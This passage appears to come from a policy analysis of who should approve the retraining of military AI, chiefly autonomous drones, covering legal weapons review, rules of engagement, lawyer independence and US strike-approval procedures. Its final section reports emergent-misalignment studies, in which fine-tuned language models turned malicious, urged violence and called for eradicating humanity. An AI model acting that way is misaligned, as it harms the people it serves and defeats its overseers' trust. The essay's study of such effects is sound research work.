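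However, the Army's rule is narrower than the department's general policy, which covers all modified weapons. Read literally, the general policy would require a lawyer to review every update that taught an underwater drone to recognise a new mine. McKee and Colclough describe a similar case from a symposium in May 2025, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors of autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks, and engineers must update the software within hours. They want the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires a new legal review, which suggests that its current rules do not settle this.

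A test based on a change's effects would separate the two cases fairly well. Retraining on pictures of tyre-covered tanks restores strikes that the reviewer already expected, while a lower firing threshold adds strikes on trucks that the approved fleet would not have struck. But nobody knows the effects for certain until engineers have tested the new model, so some testing has to come before deciding whether a review is necessary.

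### Why learning strains the review

The traditional review assumes a fixed weapon with a stated use. A lawyer who reviews a rifle asks whether a soldier can aim it at other soldiers. The lawyer leaves the choice of target to the soldier, who must tell fighters from civilians and weigh the likely harm to bystanders, duties that lawyers call distinction and proportionality. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that work. Its model applies the rules in one particular way, and retraining can change how it applies them.

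The first issue is distinction. If the drones' estimates are accurate on average, 70 of every 100 trucks they rate as 70% likely to be military will be military. The fleet would spare all 100 at a firing threshold of 80%, but at 65% it may attack them all, including the 30 civilian trucks. The law sets no minimum percentage, and Kwik notes that it accepts decisions made without certainty if they are reasonable on the information available. A reviewer would have to ask whether the drones could have looked again, whether the trucks posed an urgent threat, and how many people a wrong strike would kill.

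Retraining a model can change whether a drone's attacks are proportionate, even when the written rule stays the same. Suppose a legal opinion requires drones to hold fire when they count more than two bystanders near a truck. If a retrained model overlooks half the people in a crowd, a drone will count two bystanders where there are four, and fire.

Some systems also keep learning after activation. According to a post on the ICRC blog (2019) about the legal review of AI weapons, such learning would in effect invalidate the earlier review. Kwik considers this concern often overstated, because altering individual weights does not fundamentally change how a model behaves, but agrees that many small shifts make it hard to say when a new review is due. An armed force can freeze the model on deployment to prevent changes between reviews, but the weapon then cannot adapt to a new enemy trick until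 engineers retrain it.

Freezing a system does not remove faults it already has. Kwik imagines drones that kill several civilians over a month because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, makes them misidentify people. The testers had included local clothing but missed that angle. In another of Kwik's examples, officers use a language model to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, which leads the model to favour speed over accuracy, and the officers approve civilian targets as a result. In both cases, people learn something new about a system that has not changed. Most rules for fresh review would not cover these cases because they apply to modifications. The Belgian rule, as worded, is an exception, although Kwik places it among reviews that take place during development.

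### Proposals for repeated review

Kwik proposes "Iterative Review", in which legal approval is always provisional. Lawyers approve a system if they reasonably believe, on the available evidence, that forces can use it lawfully. The armed force then collects data from operations without waiting for complaints, and the lawyers revise their opinion as they learn more. In the clothing example, they might ban the drones from regions where people wear the pattern.

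Commanders would have to act before an institutional review finished, because Kwik expects one to take longer than the month in which the imagined deaths occur. In the scenario, several platoons each see what looks like an isolated accident. If they share their reports, they can recognise that the drones are misidentifying local people, even without knowing why. A commander might then stop using the drones, or fly them only after checking that no local civilians are nearby. Checking only for distinctive clothing would be unreasonable, because nobody has yet confirmed that clothing is the cause.

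This system needs staff, communications and a way to track civilian harm after strikes, and Kwik acknowledges that armed forces rarely maintain all of them. It is also only a recommendation, because the text of Article 36 offers little support for a duty to keep reviewing weapons after adoption. Kwik assumes throughout that users act in good faith and that failures are accidents. The drone retraining, however, is a deliberate choice to fire more often, so a review that looks for malfunctions might find that the new model works as intended.

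McKee and Colclough are more concerned with speed. In their Lieber Institute article, they describe the Army's central legal office as a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation like that seen in Ukraine. They suggest that lawyers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or that headquarters approve a base system and let lawyers in each theatre of war review modifications. They also propose a board that uses AI to sort requests and fast-track the urgent ones.

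Moving reviews closer to the front makes them less independent. A unit's lawyer can learn quickly how a retrained drone behaves, but works beside the commander who asked for the change and may have no engineer to consult. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles already prevent lawyers in tactical units from acting as a barrier against misuse of the military. It would be sensible to let field lawyers clear recognition updates but leave changes in firing thresholds to headquarters.

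International commitments add little on this point. A non-binding declaration on military AI, endorsed by 47 states as of November 2023, says states should take steps "such as legal reviews" to keep their use of AI lawful. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* lists the declaration's ten measures. Under one of them, states should make sure that continuously updating systems keep their critical safety features. The Pentagon's directive already has a similar requirement, but a drone that became more aggressive could still meet it.

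### What a lawyer can judge about the drones

A lawyer can judge the rule the engineers intend to teach the drones. If commanders want the drones to fire at 65% everywhere, the lawyer can object that the rule makes no allowance for a drone that has time to circle and look again. If they want 65% only when a truck is approaching friendly troops and no bystanders are visible, the lawyer may find the rule lawful. This part of the work resembles reviewing rules of engagement, which military lawyers already do.

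Lawyers can also check whether the tests cover everyone the law protects, including farm workers, medics, wounded fighters and surrendering soldiers. An engineer may think of a surrendering soldier as a rare case of "enemy", while a lawyer will know that the soldier is no longer a lawful target. If the test set contains 5,000 scenes of trucks and none of ambulances or surrenders, a lawyer can see the gap without understanding the model.

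A lawyer cannot tell from a perfect test result whether a model has learned the rule against attacking soldiers who surrender. Suppose engineers show the drones 300 scenes of surrender and the drones fire in none of them. A model that fails in 1% of such scenes would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. The scenes may also share a feature that has nothing to do with surrender. If every soldier in them raises both hands in daylight, the model may have learned to hold fire only when it sees that outline, and may fail at dusk or when a wounded soldier can raise only one arm. Lawyers can ask for scenes like these, but they depend on engineers to produce them, run the tests and look for other shortcuts the model may have learned.

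Buchan, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), argues that a review should also help inform commanders how they can use AI lawfully. For the drones, a useful legal opinion would state the rule the lawyer approved, the kinds of people and places included in the tests, and the conditions under which the approval no longer holds. A later reviewer could then compare the next version with these details.

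### The duty to refuse unlawful orders

Engineers who want a military model to refuse some instructions can copy the standard for soldiers. Soldiers must obey lawful orders and may normally presume that an order is lawful, but they must refuse one that is manifestly unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners. When US military courts tried Lieutenant William Calley for the killings at My Lai, the test was whether a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that the order was unlawful. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

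The "manifestly unlawful" standard provides clear examples for training models to refuse orders. It is a poor guide to other cases because it is meant to decide when a subordinate is guilty, and it deliberately leaves doubtful orders to superiors and their lawyers. An instruction to fire at trucks with a 65% chance of being military is not manifestly unlawful, so a model trained to meet the human standard perfectly would carry it out.

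"Ordinary sense" is also hard to turn into training examples. A soldier told to clear a building can see that the people inside are patients, but a model may receive only coordinates and a target category. The same instruction can be lawful in one place and criminal in another. People also disagree about how the duty to refuse illegal orders works in practice. In November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly and five other members of Congress released a video telling troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later censured Kelly for it.

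Manifestly unlawful orders are rare, so even an accurate model can refuse far more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose one instruction in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and a model classifies 99% of both lawful and unlawful instructions correctly. In 10,000 instructions, it will almost certainly refuse the unlawful one, but also about 100 lawful ones. Commanders would soon ask engineers to retrain the model to refuse less, and a lawyer would have to judge whether the new version still refuses manifestly unlawful instructions.

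### How independent are military lawyers?

A lawyer's approval is a weak safeguard if the people who want the retraining can dictate it. US law offers some protection. For the Army, *10 U.S.C. § 7037* (FindLaw) forbids any officer or employee of the Defense Department to interfere with the independent advice that the Judge Advocate General gives to the service's leaders, or that judge advocates (uniformed lawyers) give to commanders. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes similar protection for the top lawyers of the other services and for the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

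These laws protect military lawyers' ability to give advice but do not require anyone to take it. They also did not prevent Hegseth from dismissing the Army's top lawyer, Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, and the Air Force's, Lieutenant General Charles Plummer, in February 2025. Some accounts, including Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025), count three dismissals, but according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), the Navy's top lawyer had already left in late 2024 and the acting replacement stayed in the post.

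Hegseth told reporters that the removals were necessary to prevent "roadblocks" to the president's orders. He also said, in an interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, that the department wanted lawyers who "give sound constitutional advice". Elected leaders and their appointees are entitled to choose senior officers, and a lawyer can obstruct a lawful policy. But *Is independent, nonpartisan legal advice from military lawyers on the chopping block?* (2025) points out that uniformed lawyers, unlike politically appointed ones, do not normally change with the administration. The Independent reports that on two earlier occasions officials had told Berger to "stop meddling" or had ignored the general in favour of civilian Pentagon lawyers.

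The dismissals are directly relevant to weapons reviews because Army lawyers conduct those reviews in the Judge Advocate General's name. No public evidence shows that the change of leadership altered the result of any review. However, a reviewer who remembers the dismissals might still soften an unwelcome opinion, and outsiders could not detect this because the military publishes almost nothing about its reviews.

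The seniority of military lawyers also matters. After the attacks of September 2001, several top military lawyers warned against torturing detainees, but as two-star officers they were often too junior to attend the meetings where civilian leaders discussed it. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, recounts how Congress responded in 2008 by raising the top lawyers' posts to three stars. Congress dropped that requirement in the defence act for 2017, though the top lawyers kept the rank until 2025. Their successors in the Army, Navy and Air Force were two-star officers.

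Congress has since required the Defense Secretary to report the removal of a service's top lawyer, and the reason for it, within five days. This makes a dismissal more visible but does not restrict the grounds for it. Other changes have affected how much legal expertise is available. In August 2025 Hegseth authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. By June 2026 the Senate was advancing a measure to investigate that use of military lawyers and their work as federal prosecutors (Ioanes, 2026, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*).

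The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), a memorandum that Hegseth signed in March, might strengthen uniformed lawyers. It recommends that they issue "dispositive" opinions on the law of armed conflict, meaning opinions that settle the question. It assigns acquisition and contract law to civilian lawyers, requires the two groups to coordinate, and directs the services to preserve the independence that statutes guarantee. It also lets the services' secretaries recommend their top lawyers for promotion to three-star rank.

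Under that division, uniformed lawyers would decide whether the retrained drones' new firing rule was lawful, while civilian lawyers would handle the contract that determined whether the company had to hand over its test data. If the contract did not secure the data, the uniformed lawyers would have the authority to rule on the drones' lawfulness but would lack the evidence they needed to do so.

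Further changes to the military legal system may follow. Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) reports that Hegseth announced the review in May 2026, after disbanding an independent panel of 13 experts that reported to Congress. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's general counsel, a civilian, leads the new panel, and criticises it for lacking independence. In July the chairman's legal counsel, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, whose office advises the working group for the senior review, announced a retirement nearly a year early. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reports that Widmar gave family reasons, and the departure is weak evidence of pressure. The Pentagon was still calling a review "forthcoming" on 4 November, in a news story listed in Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming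 Review of Military Legal System* (2026).

### Should the lawyer have a veto?

Military lawyers already have something close to a veto over new weapons, since a service cannot field one without a legal review. Retraining can change a weapon's behaviour as much as a new design, so there is a good case for giving lawyers the same power over retraining. Legality also differs from the other matters in dispute because nobody in the chain of command has authority to approve an unlawful attack, whereas a minister may, within the law, accept some risk to bystanders for a military gain. The warnings about torture show what can happen when leaders are free to ignore correct legal advice.

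A defence secretary who wanted the drones retrained could still replace a lawyer who vetoed the change, much as Hegseth replaced two advisers. The veto might also encourage future secretaries to choose lawyers for their loyalty. But it would make disagreements more likely to be recorded, because leaders can disregard advice without telling anyone but would have to remove or formally overrule an approver. Removing a service's top lawyer would now also require an explanation to Congress.

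The case for keeping lawyers as advisers rests on accountability. American officers summarise the current relationship between commanders and military lawyers, known as JAGs, as "JAGs advise; commanders decide". Baker and colleagues explain that commanders answer for everything their units do, whatever advice they receive. If a lawyer also had to sign, a commander might treat the signature as proof that the retraining was acceptable in every respect. After a wrongful strike, the commander could point to the lawyer, who could reply that the engineers had supplied the tests. Commanders might also be less frank with a lawyer who could stop their plans.

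Much of this objection depends on what the signature covers. A lawyer who certifies only that the intended rule is lawful, and that the tests include the people the law protects, takes no responsibility for whether the change is wise. The commander would still be responsible for requesting the change and for how the drones were used. Frankness is harder to secure through careful wording, but a lawyer who can withhold approval until the evidence arrives has more leverage over a reluctant programme office than one who can only ask for it.

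A narrow veto is therefore the more convincing arrangement. The lawyer could stop a retraining only with a written finding that the intended rule would be unlawful or that the tests left out protected people. The lawyer would advise on everything else. In the drone example, the lawyer could block a lower threshold if nobody had tested the new model on ambulances.

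## Commanders, political leaders and the rules for using force

A lawyer with a narrow veto could block unlawful retraining but could not choose among lawful dispositions for the AI. For human troops, political leaders and commanders make that choice through rules of engagement. These rules are the closest human counterpart to an AI's trained disposition, because they set how readily thousands of people will use force in situations nobody has yet seen.

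US ground troops who invaded Iraq in 2003 carried their rules on a pocket-sized card, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. The card had the force of an order, which troops must follow unless it is manifestly unlawful. But soldiers still had to judge whether the driver of an approaching truck meant harm. The US standing rules say that rules "can never substitute for their sound judgment", referring to commanders, and that no list of actions defines hostile intent in every case. In a drone's AI model, the same weights encode both the rule and the judgement, so engineers who retrain the model to fire sooner may also change what it classifies as a threat.

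### How the United States writes its rules

The current standing rules date from June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a partly redacted copy in response to a freedom of information request. The Secretary of Defense, a civilian, approves the rules, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs issues them, and the Joint Staff's operations directorate maintains them. They cover US operations abroad in general terms, so commanders adapt them to each region and mission.

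Each headquarters drafts its own version of the rules as it plans an operation. In a crisis, the operations staff lead the work and the command's senior lawyer assists them. According to Just Security, weapons experts and civil affairs officers, who deal with the local population, often take part, and the commander approves the result. As many as nine lower levels of command then add detail, and each version must stay within the limits set by the one above it.

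*Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for US military lawyers, describes three purposes for the rules: carrying out national policy, serving the mission and keeping within the law. These match the responsibilities of civilian officials, commanders and lawyers quite closely, but the three groups do not have equal authority. Lawyers help write the rules and teach them to the troops, while commanders are "ultimately responsible". The United States therefore combines three kinds of judgement in one text, which one person approves at each level.

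One part of the standing rules requires joint approval. When the Pentagon details troops to another federal agency, for example to support the Border Patrol, the Secretary and that agency must both approve the rules for using force. In an evacuation of US citizens from a foreign country, by contrast, the ambassador helps to develop the rules, but the military chain of command gives final approval.

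### Who may tighten or loosen the rules

Commanders adapt the standing rules by adding numbered "supplemental measures". Measures 001 to 099 need the Secretary's approval. Combatant commanders can approve measures 100 to 199 unless the Secretary withholds that power, and lower commanders can use the rest unless a superior forbids it.

According to *Rules of Engagement*, the measures reserved for senior leaders generally permit something that the standing rules restrict, while lower commanders can use only measures that add restrictions. In one of the standing rules' sample messages, a task force commander worried about crime asks a superior for permission to use riot control agents, including pepper spray, to protect people and buildings. In another, US forces receive an order to stay 50 nautical miles from the coasts of two countries in a border conflict. Lower commanders could impose that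 kind of restriction themselves.

A commander does not need permission to tighten rules that the Secretary has approved, but must notify the Secretary through the chairman as soon as practicable. The Secretary can then reverse a restriction that obstructs government policy.

A commander may not tighten the rules so far that unit commanders lose the right and obligation to defend their units and other US forces nearby. Unit commanders need permission to loosen the rules on certain subjects only. Abroad, they may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted or reserved for higher approval. But inside the United States, they need the Secretary's agreement to use any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already approve.

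### Could retraining follow the same pattern?

Under a similar rule for retraining, a commander could have the drones retrained to hold fire more often and then notify the Secretary, but would need a superior's approval to make them hold fire less often. Unlike a requirement for unanimous approval, this rule would not let one approver keep an overly aggressive model in service by vetoing a change.

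The default for overseas operations would suit retraining badly, because a commander could treat a new disposition as another lawful tactic unless the Secretary had expressly reserved the decision. The domestic default is safer, because any change in how readily the drones fire would need approval unless the Secretary had delegated the decision.

It is also hard to tell which changes are restrictions. An order to stay 50 miles from a coast only removes options, but retraining for caution can add new strikes. Suppose a fleet holds fire in 10% of ambiguous scenes, each containing one truck, and engineers retrain it to hold fire in 30%. In the worst case, the new model would hold fire only where the old one would have fired. In every 1,000 scenes, it would then attack 100 trucks that the approved version would have spared, even though it holds fire more often overall.

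Engineers can create a true restriction by leaving the approved weights unchanged and adding a condition outside the model. For example, a drone might fire on a truck only if the model recommends it and the truck is more than 500 metres from a village. The approved model would also have recommended any such strike in that scene, so a commander could reasonably impose the condition first and report it afterwards. Retraining the model to be more cautious should qualify for the same treatment only if tests show almost no new engagements.

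A change that only restricts what a drone may do can still lead to deaths. If an outpost stands beside the village and its soldiers expect the drones to stop approaching trucks, the 500-metre condition leaves them exposed. Any rule that lets commanders restrict a drone's behaviour would need an exception for self-defence, like the one in the standing rules.

Some updates loosen the rules for using force even though they look like improvements in recognition. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, US troops may attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a hostile act. Adding a new militia's trucks to the drones' list of targets has the same effect, so it should need the same authority. Teaching the drones to recognise enemy tanks covered in tyres does not loosen the rules, because the tanks were already targets.

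Retraining can also change what the drones treat as a sign of imminent attack. Under the standing rules, people at any level may judge that an attack is imminent, and "imminent" does not have to mean immediate. If a retrained model detected hostile intent more often, more uses of force would therefore be treated as self-defence, which needs no further permission. A commander should not be able to approve that change alone merely because its purpose is to protect troops.

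### The 2013 guidance on strikes outside war zones

For some counterterrorism strikes, presidents have gone beyond general rules and required senior officials to approve the targets. In May 2013 President Barack Obama's administration issued *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), which covered strikes and capture operations outside the United States and "areas of active hostilities". For a strike on a named person, the process worked as follows:

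1. An agency that carried out strikes proposed an operational plan. It stated the objectives, the legal basis, how long the authority would last, and which strike and surveillance equipment the agency might use. After lawyers and senior officials had reviewed the plan, the President decided whether to approve it.
2. The agency wrote a profile of the person it wanted to target, noting gaps and contradictions in the intelligence. The National Counterterrorism Center prepared its own assessment. The agency's general counsel reviewed the legality of the strike, and lawyers consulted the Justice Department.
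3. Deputies from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security considered the case with deputies from the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the Counterterrorism Center and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The heads of these bodies, known as principals, then submitted their final positions.
4. If the relevant principals agreed unanimously, the head of the agency could approve the target after notifying the President. If they disagreed and the agency still wanted to proceed, or if the target was a US person, the President decided.
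5. Before a strike, the agency needed near certainty that the target was present and near certainty that it would not injure or kill non-combatants. It also had to assess that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable alternative existed.
6. Within 48 hours of the strike, the agency had to report the result, including any collateral damage.

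Under this process, if one principal objected to a strike, the President made the decision. The procedure suits retraining better than the Pentagon's senior review does, because the review has no such way to break a deadlock. If a commander objected to making the drones more cautious, an elected leader would decide, so the commander could not block the policy alone. But the President could not personally settle every dispute over a software update, so the rule would have to cover only major changes.

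The 2013 guidance also had the agency's lawyers determine whether a target was lawful before officials considered whether striking it was wise. Changes to an approved plan generally had to go through the same review as the original. A similar rule for the drones would prevent an office from getting approval for a cautious fleet and later making it aggressive through updates.

The guidance gave no number for "near certainty". Suppose it meant a 95% chance that a strike would harm no non-combatant. If an agency carried out 20 strikes at exactly that level, on average one would harm a non-combatant. The hypothetical fleet that holds fire in 10% of ambiguous scenes fires in 900 of every 1,000, so even at 95%, an average of 45 strikes would harm non-combatants. A standard that works for a few strikes, each with its own file, can therefore permit many deaths when a fleet applies it automatically.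 A drone that fires when it is only 65% sure that a truck is military would not meet the standard on any reasonable reading.

### How later presidents moved the decision

President Donald Trump's first administration replaced the guidance with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies now proposed "operating principles", which could authorise a continuing campaign and specify who could approve each operation. Proposals to target a terrorist group for the first time needed the President's approval, as did some other cases, which are partly redacted in the public version. Otherwise, the deputies could give final agreement if no agency objected. The new rules kept the requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm non-combatants.

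In 2022 President Joe Biden took back decisions that had been made at lower levels. Under the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the President approved the plan for each country, as well as each named person whom agencies could target with lethal force. An agency that wanted to depart from the targeting criteria needed the President's approval for a "variance", either in the country plan or case by case. Any change to a country plan had to go through the full approval process again.

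In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to choose targets. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that he signed it at a meeting with leaders of US Africa Command, and that it was unclear whether other commands had received the same instructions. Lamothe, in The Washington Post, cited a defence official who said commanders could now carry out operations without high-level approvals the Biden administration had required.

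| | Who approves | Standard for protecting non-combatants |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The agency head if the principals are unanimous; otherwise the President | Near certainty of no harm |
| 2017 | Officials named in the operating principles, with presidential approval for new groups | Near certainty of no harm |
| 2022 | The President, for each named target | Near certainty of no harm, unless the President approves a variance |
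| 2025 | Commanders, with fewer high-level approvals | Not stated in public accounts |

From 2013 to 2022, the level of approval changed twice while the written standard for civilian harm stayed almost the same. A government can therefore delegate decisions about retraining without formally lowering its standards. But a commander may interpret a standard such as "near certainty" less strictly than a president would.

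The changes also show that civilian approval does not always restrain force. Hegseth, a civilian, told generals and admirals in 2025 that the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". A civilian official might want the drones to be more aggressive than their commander does. Civilian control lets elected leaders and their appointees make that choice, within the law. Congress can at least require them to explain it. In its defence act for 2014, it ordered the Pentagon to describe how it selected and approved targets, which led to the *Report on Process of Determining Targets of Lethal or Capture Operations*.

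### Evidence on delay and civilian harm

Officials justified the 2025 easing of airstrike restrictions mainly as a way to act faster. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) cites an official who said military leaders thought the White House had been too involved in approving strikes, which slowed the response to time-sensitive targets. A senior defence official told CBS News that the streamlined process could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and unintended civilian deaths.

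In 2011 and 2012, before the 2013 guidance, a strike in Yemen or Somalia needed agreement from seven decision makers, including the President, and a single dissent halted it, according to a leaked military study. The Intercept, which published the study in 2015, reported that the President took an average of 58 days to approve a target. The process was slow, but that figure does not measure how many dangerous people escaped during the delay or how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

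A comparison of civilian deaths before and after 2025 would also be hard to interpret, because the administration changed several safeguards at once. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Hegseth for replacing top military lawyers and abolishing "civilian environment teams", which worked to limit harm during operations. If civilian deaths rose, the cause might be faster approval, the loss of those teams or a change in targets.

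Quick approval matters less for most retraining than for strikes. A person in a moving car may be out of reach within minutes, whereas engineers usually need days or longer to collect examples, retrain a model and test it. Approvers could examine the proposed rule during that work. Urgent recognition updates are an exception, but they seldom require a new decision about acceptable risk.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

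On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and many Afghans, and US forces believed the car's driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, including seven children.

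Commanders treated the strike as self-defence, so it did not go through the White House's process for approving targets. According to the military, the commander of the cell tracking the car had delegated authority to order the strike. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, later publicly accepted full responsibility.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reported in November 2021 that nobody had broken the law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication failures. The team had followed the car for about eight hours and interpreted ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child at the scene, though he thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended, among other things, that strike teams act to counter confirmation bias.

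Said left decisions about discipline to the chain of command. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted a recommendation that nobody be punished. It came from McKenzie, who had publicly taken responsibility, and General Richard Clarke, the head of US Special Operations Command.

One commander held the authority to order the Kabul strike, so it is poor evidence that requiring many approvals dilutes responsibility. It does show that responsibility can be diluted even when only one person approves a strike. The commander relied on analysts, drone crews and intelligence reports. Together, the mistakes of all these people caused a disaster, and no one was punished. Experiments on shared responsibility are a better test of whether extra approvers make each person check less.

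A single accountable approver for the drones could escape consequences in the same way, by saying that the engineers' tests looked sound. To hold approvers responsible, whether there is one or three, a defence ministry would have to record what each approver knew and was required to check, and let someone outside that approver's chain of command investigate failures.

### What commanders can judge

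Commanders know the tempo of the fighting. If operators can usually answer a drone's request for a second opinion within 20 seconds, holding fire to ask does little harm. If enemy jamming cuts the link for hours, nobody can answer and the target may escape. Laboratory tests do not show which situation the fleet will face next month.

Commanders also know the local threat, which affects how a model's estimates should be interpreted. Suppose engineers trained the drones in an area where half the ambiguous trucks were military, and the model estimates from one truck's features that it is 70% likely to be military. This means the features are 7/3 times as common among military trucks as among civilian ones. In a sector where civilians have fled and 80% of such trucks are military, the features raise the odds from 4 to 1 to about 9.3 to 1, or a 90% chance that the truck is military. In a farming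 district where only 20% are military, the same features imply a chance of about 37%. A commander who knows the district can tell engineers that a single threshold will not work in both places.

Troops plan around what they expect the drones to do. A platoon may cross an open road because the drones have always stopped approaching vehicles. If a retrained model makes the drones hold fire more often, the platoon needs to know before it crosses. The standing rules require staffs to ensure that the whole force uses only the latest version of the rules, and to monitor training on them. A commander is well placed to decide when a retrained model should enter service and whether the troops have had time to adjust.

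However, commanders' position can distort their judgement of risk. They see the soldiers shelled by a truck that escaped, but may never learn that a truck they destroyed carried farm workers. If nobody investigates on the ground, that strike may be recorded as a success. Fear or recent losses can also easily sway the estimate of how many local trucks are military. In Kabul, a team expecting a second bombing took innocent behaviour as confirmation of an attack.

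A commander who has requested a change has a stake in approving it. Commanders should therefore explain in writing why they need the retraining and what they expect it to achieve, while other people estimate the harm to civilians from investigations of past strikes. The commander's approval would confirm that the change met a real military need and that the troops were ready for it, but it would not be the main safeguard for civilians.

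### Which commander would approve?

Several officers could claim the right to approve retraining for the drone fleet. The commander of the unit that flies the drones knows them best but cannot judge how a change would affect other regions. The regional combatant commander directs operations in the unit's region and answers to the Secretary of Defense and the President.

A new organisation may soon also have a claim to a role in approving changes. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the US military. It would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would create a component under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The target date for establishing the command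 is 1 October 2027.

Hegseth wants the new Autonomous Warfare Command to have a four-star leader and "service-like authorities", which suggests powers normally held by the Army, Navy or Air Force. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he plans to "fuse procurement with operations" and let troops, engineers and entrepreneurs adapt their systems rapidly. The plan would move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

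This arrangement could improve retraining, because engineers would hear quickly from the people who use the drones. It could also weaken review, because a commander who bought the drones, set the retraining goals and approved the new model would be checking their own work. A commander whose mission is to spread autonomous systems quickly might also be reluctant to hold back an update.

The regional commander is better placed to approve a change in how readily the drones fire, because that commander knows the threat and directs the forces that rely on them. The new command could run the tests, maintain the approved versions and advise. But regional commanders may disagree. One fighting in an empty desert might want the drones to hold fire in 10% of ambiguous scenes, while another near towns might want 30%. If both use the same weights, either each can veto the other's preference or someone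 above them must choose. Engineers could avoid much of this conflict by keeping a common model for recognising vehicles and setting the firing threshold separately for each region, provided that regional commanders still needed senior approval to lower it.

The Pentagon has not publicly settled who would have the authority to approve changes to military AI models. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the command's first commander. The milestones Vincent lists also include consulting Congress on the command's powers by the end of 2026, but none concerns the approval of changes to AI models. A portfolio manager for unmanned systems may also be involved. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Hegseth had ordered the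 creation of this position, which would report directly to senior leadership.

A new combatant command with such broad powers would normally need legislation, which Congress could use to specify who may approve retraining. According to the November memo, however, the Secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not act. The Secretary could then decide by internal order which commander controls how the drones are trained to behave.

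## What retraining experiments let an approver know

Approvers would have to judge a retrained model from its training data and test results. In many experiments, researchers have retrained a model for one purpose and then measured what else changed. Nearly all of these experiments used language models, so the findings apply most directly to headquarters software that helps officers analyse targets. The drones' recognition model also learns by adjusting its weights, but the side effects of retraining it could differ in kind and size.

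### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It proposed violence as a quick way to make money. It also called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

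Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each field. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked every copy 44 questions designed to reveal malicious or unethical tendencies. The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

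The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones, which makes it harder for an approver to judge a change by reading the training data. Only a specialist would notice one wrong detail in a technical answer, unlike advice never to see a doctor, which anyone would notice.

Other researchers have since found the effect in more models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports a 2026 experiment with two OpenAI models and two Qwen models, in which alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code.

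Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, because minor features of the training data strongly influenced the results. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers evened out superficial differences in the data while keeping its meaning, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. Technical signals recorded during training did not reliably show when behaviour was changing.

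Most of these experiments also used deliberately bad data. When Wang and colleagues instead trained models on ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. So routine retraining will not usually produce a malicious model. But if superficial features of the data can decide the outcome, an approver is even less likely to predict it from the meaning of the examples.

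### Similar scores, different changes

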